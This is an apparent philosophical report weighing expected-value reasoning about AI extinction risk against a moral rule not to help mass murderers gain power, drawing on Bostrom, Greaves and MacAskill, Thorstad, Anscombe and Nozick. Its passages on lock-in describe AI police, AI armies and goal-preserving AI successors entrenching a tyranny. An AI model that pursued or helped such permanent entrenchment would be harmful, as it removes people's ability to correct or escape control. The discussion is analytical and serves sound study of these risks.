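# Whether the prohibition on empowering mass murderers should override expected-value reasoning about existential risk

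## The choice and the ideas needed to follow it

The course of action most likely to prevent human extinction may also make it more likely that people responsible for mass atrocities end up in control of the world, while the course that keeps them out of power may carry a higher risk that everyone dies. One answer is to weigh the possible results by their probabilities and choose the course with the higher expected value. Another is that helping mass murderers gain power is wrong, and that good results do not excuse it. The second answer relies on "the prohibition", a moral rule against helping people responsible for mass atrocities gain control over others. An "atrocity ruler" is a person or governing group responsible for mass killing who would control humanity's future.

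The version that people argue about today concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Suppose the officials of one country can either race to build it or slow down until researchers know how to control it. If they race, there is a 30% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of an atrocity ruler, and a 65% chance of a tolerable future. If they slow down, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, but a rival government run by mass murderers gets time to catch up. The chance of an atrocity ruler then rises to 30%, and the chance of a tolerable future falls to 60%. These numbers are invented to show the structure of the choice, and nobody knows the real ones. In this example, slowing down raises humanity's chance of survival from 70% to 90%, but all of the added survival is under an atrocity ruler.

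The example assumes that the rival's leaders are guilty of mass atrocities and that slowing down counts as helping them. Both assumptions need their own arguments, and the second is open to doubt because officials who slow down give the rival only time. In a starker version without that doubt, the officials hand their research to the rival because its laboratory is more careful than their own.

### How the question surfaced in 2026

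The case for slowing down starts from the risk of extinction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, wrote in *The Problem* that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods" (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). A common objection is that a country that slows down may lose to China.

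In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, attacked one form of that objection. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) criticises people who would rather the United States race than accept a slowdown in which China might align AI systems to Xi Jinping's values. "CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had time to reflect. Habryka expects that even a very bad leader's CEV would produce a future far better than an empty one, and so called the contest a game "much better to be won by someone, rather than no one". Some readers disagreed sharply, including Thane Ruthenis, who put the expected value of Putin getting artificial general intelligence below that of extinction.

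That exchange was mostly about how good or bad a future under such a ruler would be. A few weeks later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) raised a different worry in *What Deontological Bars?* (audio version released May 20 by The Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026). AI safety writers commonly use "deontological bar" to mean a hard rule that limits the pursuit of good results, and Alexander asked which of these rules bind people who work on AI safety. He described a split between people who want to help the least irresponsible AI companies win the race and people who want to pause or ban the research. Each camp is a little nervous that the other is breaking such a rule. One of his hypotheticals comes close to the choice above. One company's product has a 90% chance of ending the world, another's has an 80% chance of taking it over, and supporting the second company looks to some people like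 endorsing evil.

This report's question combines the concerns of two writers, neither of whom stated the prohibition explicitly. Habryka was defending the value of a future that other people find repellent, and Scott Alexander was writing about AI companies and political activists, not mass murderers.

Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (Wright, Tabassi and Chan, 2026) discusses a practical form of the same trade-off that governments and companies were facing. By September, according to Mint's *America versus China*, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to "pace the frontier" of AI development, slowing it only as far as they could while staying ahead of Chinese AI. President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Slowing down without giving up the lead is an attempt to avoid the choice,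 and so is an agreement between the rivals. In November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Governments have more than two options, but the two-option version is still useful for finding out what someone would do if the others failed.

### Results, probabilities and catastrophe

No standard text in moral philosophy states the prohibition as a named principle, so a defender has to assemble it from work on several subjects: moral limits on what one may do to bring about good results; complicity, or responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong; whether, and at what point, high stakes override a moral limit; and the benefits of people following rules.

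The prohibition has to be defended against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses the example of a promise. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, and having made the promise carries no weight by itself. Similarly, a consequentialist deciding whether to help a murderer counts what the murderer goes on to do with the power, how other people react, and every other effect, but adds no further penalty because the help went to a murderer.

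Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, so consequentialists disagree about which ones count. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, distinguishes versions of consequentialism that judge an act by its actual consequences from those that judge it by its expected value. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia article, gives a reason for judging by what the agent can foresee. Calling an act wrong implies blame, and it would be strange to blame someone for saving a baby if the rescue led to harms that no one could have predicted. The choice between racing and slowing down is made under deep uncertainty, so the expected-value version is the one that matters here.

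Expected value is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 50% chance of saving 100 people, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 50 lives, so by this measure it beats a rescue that is certain to save 40. Enormous stakes can therefore outweigh a low probability. If a trillion future lives depend on a decision, and the decision has only a 1% chance of making the difference, the expected number of lives is still ten billion. *refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this holds for the long-run future generally, because discounting for doubtful assumptions takes a couple of zeros off an astronomical number and leaves it astronomical. This reasoning depends on orthodox decision theory, in which every probability counts in proportion to its size, however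 small it is.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Examples include an asteroid impact that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever escape or overthrow. Lock-in is a state of the world that can no longer be reversed, such as one group's permanent rule.

This definition causes trouble for a slogan like "minimise existential risk", because both courses in the example carry such risk. If every atrocity ruler locked in a tyranny that wasted most of humanity's potential, the total chance of existential catastrophe would be 35% for racing (30% extinction plus 5% tyranny) and 40% for slowing down (10% plus 30%). Someone who counted all existential catastrophes as equally bad would then choose to race, even though slowing down makes extinction much less likely. Someone who thought the tyranny bad but far better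 than extinction could choose to slow down. The choice therefore requires a judgement about how bad the two catastrophes are relative to each other, as well as the figures.

### Limits on what one may do

Deontology is the family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act does not depend only on its consequences. In the most familiar versions, some acts are wrong however good their results. *Deontological Ethics* (Alexander and Moore, 2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a well-known case called Transplant. Five patients are dying of organ failure, and a surgeon could save them by killing one healthy patient and taking the organs. If the deaths are the only relevant consequences, a consequentialist has to say that the surgeon should do it, while a deontologist can say that it is wrong.

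The limit on the surgeon is a constraint, meaning a moral limit on what one may do even when breaking it would have better results. Constraints of the familiar kind require each person to keep the rule even when breaking it would reduce the total number of violations. The surgeon may not murder one patient to stop two other surgeons from murdering theirs. If the prohibition is a constraint of this sort, nobody may help one atrocity ruler to power, even to keep two others out.

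A deontologist does not automatically have to accept the prohibition. Constraints usually rule out one's own killing, torture or lying, whereas someone who empowers a murderer leaves the killing to another person. Many deontologists treat that difference as important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a driver whose family will die unless he takes terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman. On one prominent view, an absolute rule would forbid him to kill the policeman himself, even to save his family, but no absolute rule forbids the drive. So besides the general idea of a constraint, a defender of the prohibition needs an account of why putting someone else in a position to do evil can be as firmly off limits as doing it oneself.

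### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: which outcome is better, which act is permissible, and which policy one should be known to follow.

The question about outcomes is whether a future under a ruler responsible for atrocities is better or worse than no human future at all. Habryka and Ruthenis disagreed about this. The question compares states of the world, regardless of who brings them about, so they could have had the same disagreement about a future that arrived by accident.

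Whether a person may do something is a separate question from whether the result would be better. Scott Alexander mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would work as a concentration camp guard if they could be a tenth less brutal than the other guards without being caught. Someone could accept that such a guard would make things somewhat better for the prisoners and still think that nobody may take the job. Similarly, someone could agree with Habryka that rule by a murderer is better than extinction and still refuse to help the murderer win.

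Policy matters here because other people react to what they expect you to do. If everyone knows that you will support whoever looks most likely to prevent extinction, an ambitious leader has a reason to make the alternatives look deadly, or to make them deadly. Habryka acknowledged this problem near the end of the post, where he allowed that it might be right to commit in advance to "blow it all up" rather than hand the future to whoever did most to wreck the commons. He would aim the commitment only at people who had made doom more likely by seizing power. He could accept it and still believe that a future under such people is better than an empty one, because the threat serves a purpose only if carrying it out would involve a loss and people believe it will be carried out anyway.

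The second and third questions are easy to confuse, as a reply to Scott Alexander's post shows. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, by the blogger TFD, argues that whether someone has crossed a bar depends on what that person believes and intends. On this view, someone who joins an AI company honestly believing it is safe has not broken a rule against helping to cause a catastrophe, even if the belief is mistaken. One commenter answered that such rules exist to override people's conclusions about consequences and to coordinate people whose beliefs and values differ. A rule does that badly if what it forbids depends on each person's beliefs. TFD's argument is a good account of when to blame an individual, but the commenter's point matters more when a group has to decide which rule to adopt.

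Consequentialists draw a similar distinction. Hooker separates what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do, and argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. A consequentialist might therefore teach the prohibition to everyone, follow it almost without thinking, and still believe that in some rare case breaking it would be right.

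The answers also affect one another. In the example above, suppose a future under an atrocity ruler would be no better than extinction. Expected value and the prohibition then both favor racing, which gives the better chance of a tolerable future and keeps the murderers out of power. Only someone who thinks life under such a ruler would be much better than extinction would have to give up expected value to follow the prohibition.

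### Four positions

People who face the choice can take one of four broad positions:

- Maximise expected value: take the course with the highest expected value, even if it makes an atrocity ruler more likely.
- Absolutism: never help such people to power, whatever the stakes, because some constraints have no exceptions.
- Threshold deontology: keep the prohibition until the harm averted by breaking it is large enough, and then break it.
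- The prohibition as a rule with good effects: keep it because people who hold to it firmly, and are known to do so, get better results than people who decide case by case. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) calls full rule-consequentialism, the good consequences of a set of rules are the only reason for choosing it, and the chosen rules then settle which acts are wrong.

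## The case for letting expected value decide

People who would let expected value decide usually start with the size of the future. If extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, then making it less likely has enormous value, and a murderous ruler would have to make the future very bad to outweigh that. This argument is strong, but on some quite ordinary assumptions it implies that officials should accept a higher risk of extinction to keep murderers out of power.

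### How much extinction would cost

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars, that advanced technology could draw enough energy from each to run 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. These figures give about 10³⁸ simulated lives per century. With only biological humans, ten billion around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Bostrom cared less about the exact figures than about how huge they are on either assumption.

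Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, although each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives even on the biological estimate. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a utilitarian, he wrote, maximising expected utility can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

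Taken alone, this supports slowing down. But Bostrom also assumed that the future lives would be worth living, reasoning that any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. A ruler who commits atrocities might have that ability and not use it, so the argument about delay does not directly apply to a choice between rulers.

Later versions of the argument use smaller numbers. In 2013 Bostrom considered a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. The best-known estimate of the risk itself is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor.

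*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most careful defence. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. The number is so high because the largest scenarios dominate the average. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. They also run the argument with 10¹⁸ beings and with 10¹⁴, the lower of which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and survives for about a million years.

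They then apply these figures to AI. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, or 100 lives on the lowest. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

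Some people don't think merely possible people count. For them, Bostrom wrote, extinction would be bad mainly because it would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person now alive. If people alive today have little chance of living to enjoy a settled galaxy, he thought, preventing extinction is still very important on this view but doesn't automatically outrank reducing poverty and disease. Preventing extinction would still count for a lot when weighed against a ruler's crimes, and the comparison would depend on how that ruler treated people alive today.

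### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Officials can race to build superintelligence or yield, letting a rival government run by mass murderers build it first. Racing gives humanity a 70% chance of survival, and a mass murderer takes control in a tenth of the worlds where humanity survives. Yielding raises the chance of survival to 90% because the rival is more careful, but a mass murderer then takes control in half of the surviving worlds. Humanity flourishes in all the other surviving worlds.

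On a scale where extinction is 0 and a flourishing future is 1, a future under an atrocity ruler has some value v, which is negative if that future is worse than extinction. Racing leads to a flourishing future with probability 0.63 and to an atrocity ruler with probability 0.07, so its expected value is 0.63 + 0.07v. Yielding leads to each of these with probability 0.45, so its expected value is 0.45 + 0.45v. Yielding has the higher expected value only if v is above about 0.47.

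| v | Racing | Yielding | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.686 | 0.81 | Yielding |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.45 | Racing |
| −1 | 0.56 | 0 | Racing |

Someone who thinks a future under the rival would be worth 40% of a free one (v = 0.4) should therefore race, even though racing triples the chance that everyone dies. At v = −1, yielding is worth no more than certain extinction. So expected value does not by itself favour yielding. v has to be estimated separately, and people disagree about it enormously.

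The break-even point depends on what yielding gives up. Yielding shifts 20 percentage points of probability from extinction to rule by murderers, gaining v per point, and 18 points from flourishing to rule by murderers, losing 1 − v per point. In the example at the start of this report, slowing down lowered the chance of a tolerable future by only five points. If a tolerable future counts as 1, the break-even value there is 0.2.

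Different probabilities can favor yielding. Suppose racing gave only a 0.4 chance of survival, again with an atrocity ruler in a tenth of surviving worlds. Yielding would then offer the better chance of a flourishing future, 0.45 against 0.36, and would have the higher expected value for any v above about −0.22. By expected value, the officials should then help mass murderers to power even if their rule would be somewhat worse than extinction.

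The size of the future doesn't affect any of these rankings, because multiplying every outcome by 10²⁴ lives scales both sides of the comparison equally. It does matter when someone weighs the outcome against something outside the calculation, such as the wrong of helping a murderer. If that wrong has a fixed weight, the astronomical figures make it look negligible.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes a related criticism of Bostrom's rule "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one of its examples, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though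 it has the lower expected value, because a certainty of 95% of the full value is worse than a 99% chance of all of it.

The paper splits the benefit of any act into two parts, one from changing the chance of catastrophe and one from changing how good the future is if catastrophe doesn't happen. The split is useful in the worked example if "catastrophe" means only extinction. When v is 0.8, yielding gains 0.196 from better odds of survival and loses 0.072 because the surviving worlds are worse on average. When v is 0, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.36. Much of the argument for yielding is only about the gain.

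### When tyranny is permanent

Ord, too, counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes. If every atrocity ruler in the worked example set up a tyranny that nobody could escape, Bostrom's maxim would therefore favour racing, because the total risk would be 0.37 for racing and 0.55 for yielding.

Much therefore depends on whether the tyranny would last. Past totalitarian regimes ended or softened in several ways. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Stalin's successors cut back the terror after he died in 1953, and China's leaders changed course after Mao's death in 1976. Mass protests helped end communist rule in much of Eastern Europe in 1989. But such regimes don't always end or soften when a leader dies, and North Korea's ruling family has passed power down twice.

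Advanced AI could block each of these ways for a regime to end. In what Greaves and MacAskill call an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence far enough ahead of others to dominate the world, so no foreign army can overthrow it. AI police prevent rebellions, and an AI army prevents coups. Before dying, the leader hands control to an AI system with the same goals or to a digital copy of the leader's brain. Greaves and MacAskill also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 work on totalitarian world government as another possible source of ways to improve the far future.

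An AI successor would have to keep the same goals for a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) assigned to enforce a constitution could maintain it indefinitely. Unlike a human dynasty, digital systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an original version to check that their goals have not drifted. The paper adds that a dictator need not have such technology at first. Ten years in power might be enough to secure another twenty, which might be enough to reach AGI. Its authors think lock-in of some kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. That includes good and mediocre arrangements as well as tyrannies, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

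The chance of escaping the regime can decide the choice. Suppose life under the ruler is worth nothing, but there is an even chance that the regime falls early and a flourishing future follows. Then v is 0.5, and yielding has a slightly higher expected value than refusing, 0.675 to 0.665. If permanent tyranny is instead worth −0.5, yielding is better only if the chance of escape exceeds about 65%. Two people may therefore agree about everything else and still choose differently because one expects the regime to end as Stalin's did and the other expects AI to preserve it forever.

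Permanent rule could also vary hugely in quality. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a ruler who wanted to build the grandest possible temples would have reason to settle the stars and keep a vast workforce. So an entrenched tyranny need not be small, and its inhabitants' lives could greatly increase or reduce the value of the future. In the worked example, v has to be an average over all these possibilities.

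### Tyranny as protection

Another argument is that an intrusive state would make humanity safer in the long run. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) presented it in *The Case for Tyranny* as a problem for his own libertarian politics and asked readers for a good reply. He calculated that if humanity lasts a million years at a population of eight billion, about 100 trillion people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

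Huemer then argued that technology is letting people produce larger effects at lower cost, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If that continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, cheaply and easily. His example is a home genetic-engineering device that could make a cute kitten or a virus as transmissible as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. Among eight billion people, somebody will want to make the virus. Culture and evolution have made murder and suicide rare, but Huemer doubts that similar forces could make such people rare enough.

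He considered controls on the most dangerous technologies and defences against them, but doubted that either would be enough, because nobody can foresee every threat and destruction usually takes fewer resources than defence. The remaining option was to watch everyone all the time, especially government officials, so that others could step in when somebody started trying to destroy the world. He left the last item on his list blank for a better alternative. He denied that he was arguing for concentration camps, censorship or a ban on private property.

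If Huemer is right, a free society that survives the arrival of superintelligence may later die out for lack of surveillance, while a tyranny may not. That would raise v relative to a free future. But this is a poor argument for rule by mass murderers in particular, because the surveillance would also have to cover the rulers, and someone who has seized the world is unlikely to submit to it. One commenter on the post replied that the state has historically been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this left the danger from individuals unsolved.

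Cremer and Kemp give reasons to doubt that concentrated power brings safety even when a threat is real. Governments have often used emergencies to gain powers that they then kept. The danger of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, which made the country less democratic and did not obviously make it safer. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency powers, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. We can't infer from the study how well a world government would prevent engineered plagues. Still, anyone who assumes that a tyrant would be good at preventing extinction needs evidence, and Huemer gives none in his argument.

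### Errors in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude. He accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument and disputes only their calculations.

One mistake concerns the period over which risk is measured. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sounds tiny, but it refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Common estimates for this century are 15% to 20%. Achieving Bostrom's reduction would therefore require making humanity roughly a hundred thousand times safer, and keeping it that safe long after anyone alive today could influence it.

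Another mistake is to ignore the other things that could kill everyone. A population of ten billion that lasted a million years would live 10¹⁶ years of life in total. If it faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the expected total is only about 4 × 10¹², because on average it lasts four more centuries. Thorstad applied this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. With a 20% background risk, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

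The remaining mistake is to assume a fixed population, usually a large one, even though standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion.

Longtermists can reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Ord supports. It holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Surviving the next century would then secure a very long future and restore most of the original value. Whether risk will fall that far is an empirical question, and people on both sides cite superintelligence as a reason.

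Thorstad's corrections do not settle whether to race or yield. Shortening every surviving future lowers the value of both courses, and the balance changes only if free and tyrannical futures face different risks later. For example, if a free world faced a 1% risk of extinction per century and a surveillance state only 0.1%, they would last about 99 and 999 centuries on average. The two futures would then have about the same total value even if a century under the tyrant were worth only a tenth as much as a free one. If life under the tyrant were worse than nothing, the extra centuries would make that future about ten times worse than if it lasted only as long as the free one. Thorstad does not make this comparison, because he models every existential catastrophe as extinction.

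His argument weakens the claim that the stakes are large enough to override any moral rule. Forty billion lives is far fewer than 10²⁴, though still about five times the number of people now alive.

### Tiny chances of enormous results

Expected value has a well-known problem with very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires gambles like this however small the chance.

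Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. Their main reply relies on an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which starts with a certain, fairly large benefit and repeatedly swaps it for one that is very slightly less likely but far larger. Each swap looks like an improvement, but the series ends in a tiny chance of something enormous. Anyone who rejects the ending has to say that at some step no increase in the benefit, however great, could make up for the slightest loss of probability, which is also hard to believe. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, defend fanaticism outright.

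The worked example doesn't depend on probabilities that small. The officials there are changing the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, and a theory that ignored changes of that size would be useless for ordinary decisions. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about societies, noting that people sensibly wear helmets to guard against one-in-a-million risks and that $1 billion of spending on AI safety might have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. An individual's effect is much smaller. A $10,000 share of that spending would reduce the risk by about one in ten billion, and a single engineer deciding whether to help a rival's laboratory may have just as little influence. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, likewise finds that on some plausible views of the world, the case for longtermism relies heavily on very small probabilities.

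Small probabilities can also count against survival. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an atrocity ruler's future would be worth 0.8, and a 1% chance that the ruler would fill space with so much suffering that it would be worth −100. The average is about −0.21, so racing is clearly better. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an extreme case, in which the value of a future has an upper limit that a decent life for everyone on Earth nearly reaches, but no lower limit. A chance of cosmic torture greater than about one in 10²² would then make human survival bad in expectation. Anyone who uses remote possibilities to argue for preserving humanity no matter what should explain why these ones don't count.

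### Whose values go into the sum

The scale from 0 to 1 works only if people know what a flourishing future is. Cremer and Kemp argue that research on existential risk has mostly relied on a narrow set of ideals, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of wellbeing, with strong longtermism and the hope that technology will transform human beings. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those.

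The standard used to value possible futures could change the result of an expected-value calculation. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition would count a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe. Someone using that standard might assign a high value to a tyranny that settled thousands of galaxies and a low value to a modest, free society. Most people would probably reverse the order. Cremer and Kemp also worry that numbers make personal guesses look objective, especially when nobody has good evidence for the probabilities. They want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and they want far more people involved in deciding which risks to take.

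A defender of expected value can accept much of this. Writing down v at least exposes the judgement to criticism, and an official who refuses to estimate it will still either race or yield. The defender can also use whatever values a democratic process produces. The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. An official who yields to a mass murderer based on a private estimate of v has made the choice for everyone, and may have made it impossible for anyone to reconsider it.

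*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) makes a sharper version of the complaint about people who work at AI companies. It argues that many influential employees lean towards total utilitarianism, which gives humans no special status. If AI systems could experience far more happiness than people, that theory would favour giving nearly all resources to the AI systems, even at a risk of human extinction. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

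In discussing the choice between racing and yielding, the essay raises the question of who has to survive. A utilitarian might assign a high v to a future in which a ruler killed most of humanity and then filled the galaxy with contented machines. The essay also quotes Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, who has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single person, so on his view the atrocity ruler may be the worse outcome.

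But the essay criticises a theory of what is valuable. Someone can maximise expected value while caring mainly about human beings, or while valuing freedom and justice for their own sake. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It does give a good reason to ask officials and companies what they are maximising before trusting their calculations.

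### From the better outcome to the right act

Even if v is 0.8 and yielding has the higher expected value, it takes a further argument to show that the officials ought to yield. Greaves and MacAskill offer one meant to persuade non-consequentialists. They argue that when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best. In support, they point to Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, which most people reject because so much is at stake. They also note that in wartime people accept that they may have to give up luxuries and live apart from their families.

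Greaves and MacAskill apply this reasoning to charitable spending and career choice, where nobody has to break a serious constraint. They do not extend it to atrocities, and they deny that strong longtermism would justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run. They think constraints as serious as the one against killing may be absolute or nearly so. They also argue that there is almost always another way to do about as much good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

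The worked example deliberately rules out any other option. The remaining question is whether helping murderers gain power breaks a constraint as serious as the one against killing people, and a full consequentialist denies that such constraints have any weight of their own. If the officials refuse to yield, they triple everyone's risk of death, and a consequentialist will ask what people get in return for bearing that risk.

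## The case for refusing whatever the stakes

An absolutist would answer that the officials should not make this trade, however high the risk of extinction. Philosophers have mostly defended constraints using other cases, such as bombing cities or framing innocent people, so a defender of the prohibition has to extend their arguments. The most useful arguments come from Elizabeth Anscombe, Robert Nozick and Bernard Williams, though only Anscombe was clearly an absolutist.

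### Anscombe on acts that nobody may weigh

In 1956 Oxford proposed to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the former US president. Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught philosophy there, opposed it at a university meeting on 1 May. A local newspaper put the "sensation" on its front page that day (Berkman 2026, *How Elizabeth Anscombe's protest changed the course of moral philosophy*). Anscombe objected that by authorising the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Truman had authorised the mass murder of Japanese civilians (Stuchlik 2024, *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*).

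In her pamphlet "Mr Truman's Degree", Elizabeth Anscombe explained why she opposed Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She wrote that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. She accepted that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time, but blamed those conditions on the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender. She thought the degree mattered because people can share in the guilt of a bad act by praising or defending it.

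Anscombe's protest against Truman's degree suggests an argument for the prohibition. If applauding a murderer is enough to share the guilt of past massacres, then giving a murderer the means to commit more is surely worse. But refusing Truman a degree would have put nobody in danger. The protest shows that Anscombe thought even slight complicity could be wrong, but not that she thought it would still be wrong if refusing might lead to everyone's death.

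In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the paper that introduced the word "consequentialism" in roughly its present sense, Anscombe (1958) wrote that the Jewish and Christian tradition forbids some things "whatever consequences threaten". These include killing the innocent for any purpose, however good, and treachery, meaning winning someone's trust and then betraying that person to enemies. The rule is strict so that fear or hope of what will follow doesn't tempt anyone to break it. On her account, a just person habitually refuses to "commit or participate in" unjust actions, whatever there is to fear from refusing.

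Defenders of the prohibition need to appeal to participation, because officials who hand their research to a government of murderers would be taking part in what that government does with it. If their own citizens also trust them, handing those citizens over looks a lot like treachery.

Anscombe thought people should not even debate some of these acts. If someone really thinks, in advance, that having an innocent person executed might be an open question, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She considered a person who thinks so in the actual crisis just normally tempted. When she read the paper aloud, someone in the audience proposed a case similar to this report's, in which a government must try and execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She replied that it would be strange to have much hope of averting a war threatened by people who would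 make such a demand. She also objected that the case assumes compliance and open defiance are the only options, when the government might pretend to comply while arranging the victim's escape.

Both replies are good advice for officials considering yielding to a murderous rival, but neither is an argument for absolutism, because both dispute facts that anyone can simply build into the hypothetical. Anscombe also distrusted that move, because she suspected that improbable hypotheticals get people used to the idea of doing something terrible, so that they later consent to similar acts in less desperate circumstances. I think this is her most useful point for an arms race, in which every government has an incentive to describe its circumstances as desperate.

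The weakest step in applying Anscombe to the prohibition is her treatment of side effects. She rejected the view, which she attributed to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that people are as responsible for the consequences they foresee as for those they intend. In her example, a man who supports a child must either do something disgraceful or go to prison. If he goes to prison, the child loses his support, but he has not abandoned the child as he would have by simply walking away. She held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions but not of their good ones. So officials who refuse to help a murderer do not become killers if extinction follows.

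Officials who yield can use the same distinction, since they aim at human survival and foresee the ruler's murders without intending or needing them. To reject this defence, an absolutist has to show that yielding is bad in itself. That is easy if the rival demands a list of dissidents to shoot in return for cooperating, because the officials would then be delivering up innocent people as a means. It is much harder if the officials only stop racing. Handing over research is an intermediate case, and Anscombe's method would be to ask whether it amounts to taking part in murder.

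She thought the idea of a moral obligation made little sense without a divine lawgiver. Believers can say that injustice never benefits anyone, even when it seems to, and trust God to make that true. Without God, the best argument she could offer was that people need virtues such as justice to flourish, and she admitted that philosophers could not yet complete the argument. She also mentioned the objection that people have to stay alive to flourish, which is hard to dismiss when acting justly would lead to extinction.

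### Nozick's side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) gave constraints a secular basis. He warned against a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. If a mob were rampaging through a town over some crime, a utilitarian of rights could calm it by punishing someone known to be innocent, because one unjust punishment would prevent many murders. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, meaning that people may pursue their goals only in ways that do not violate anyone's rights.

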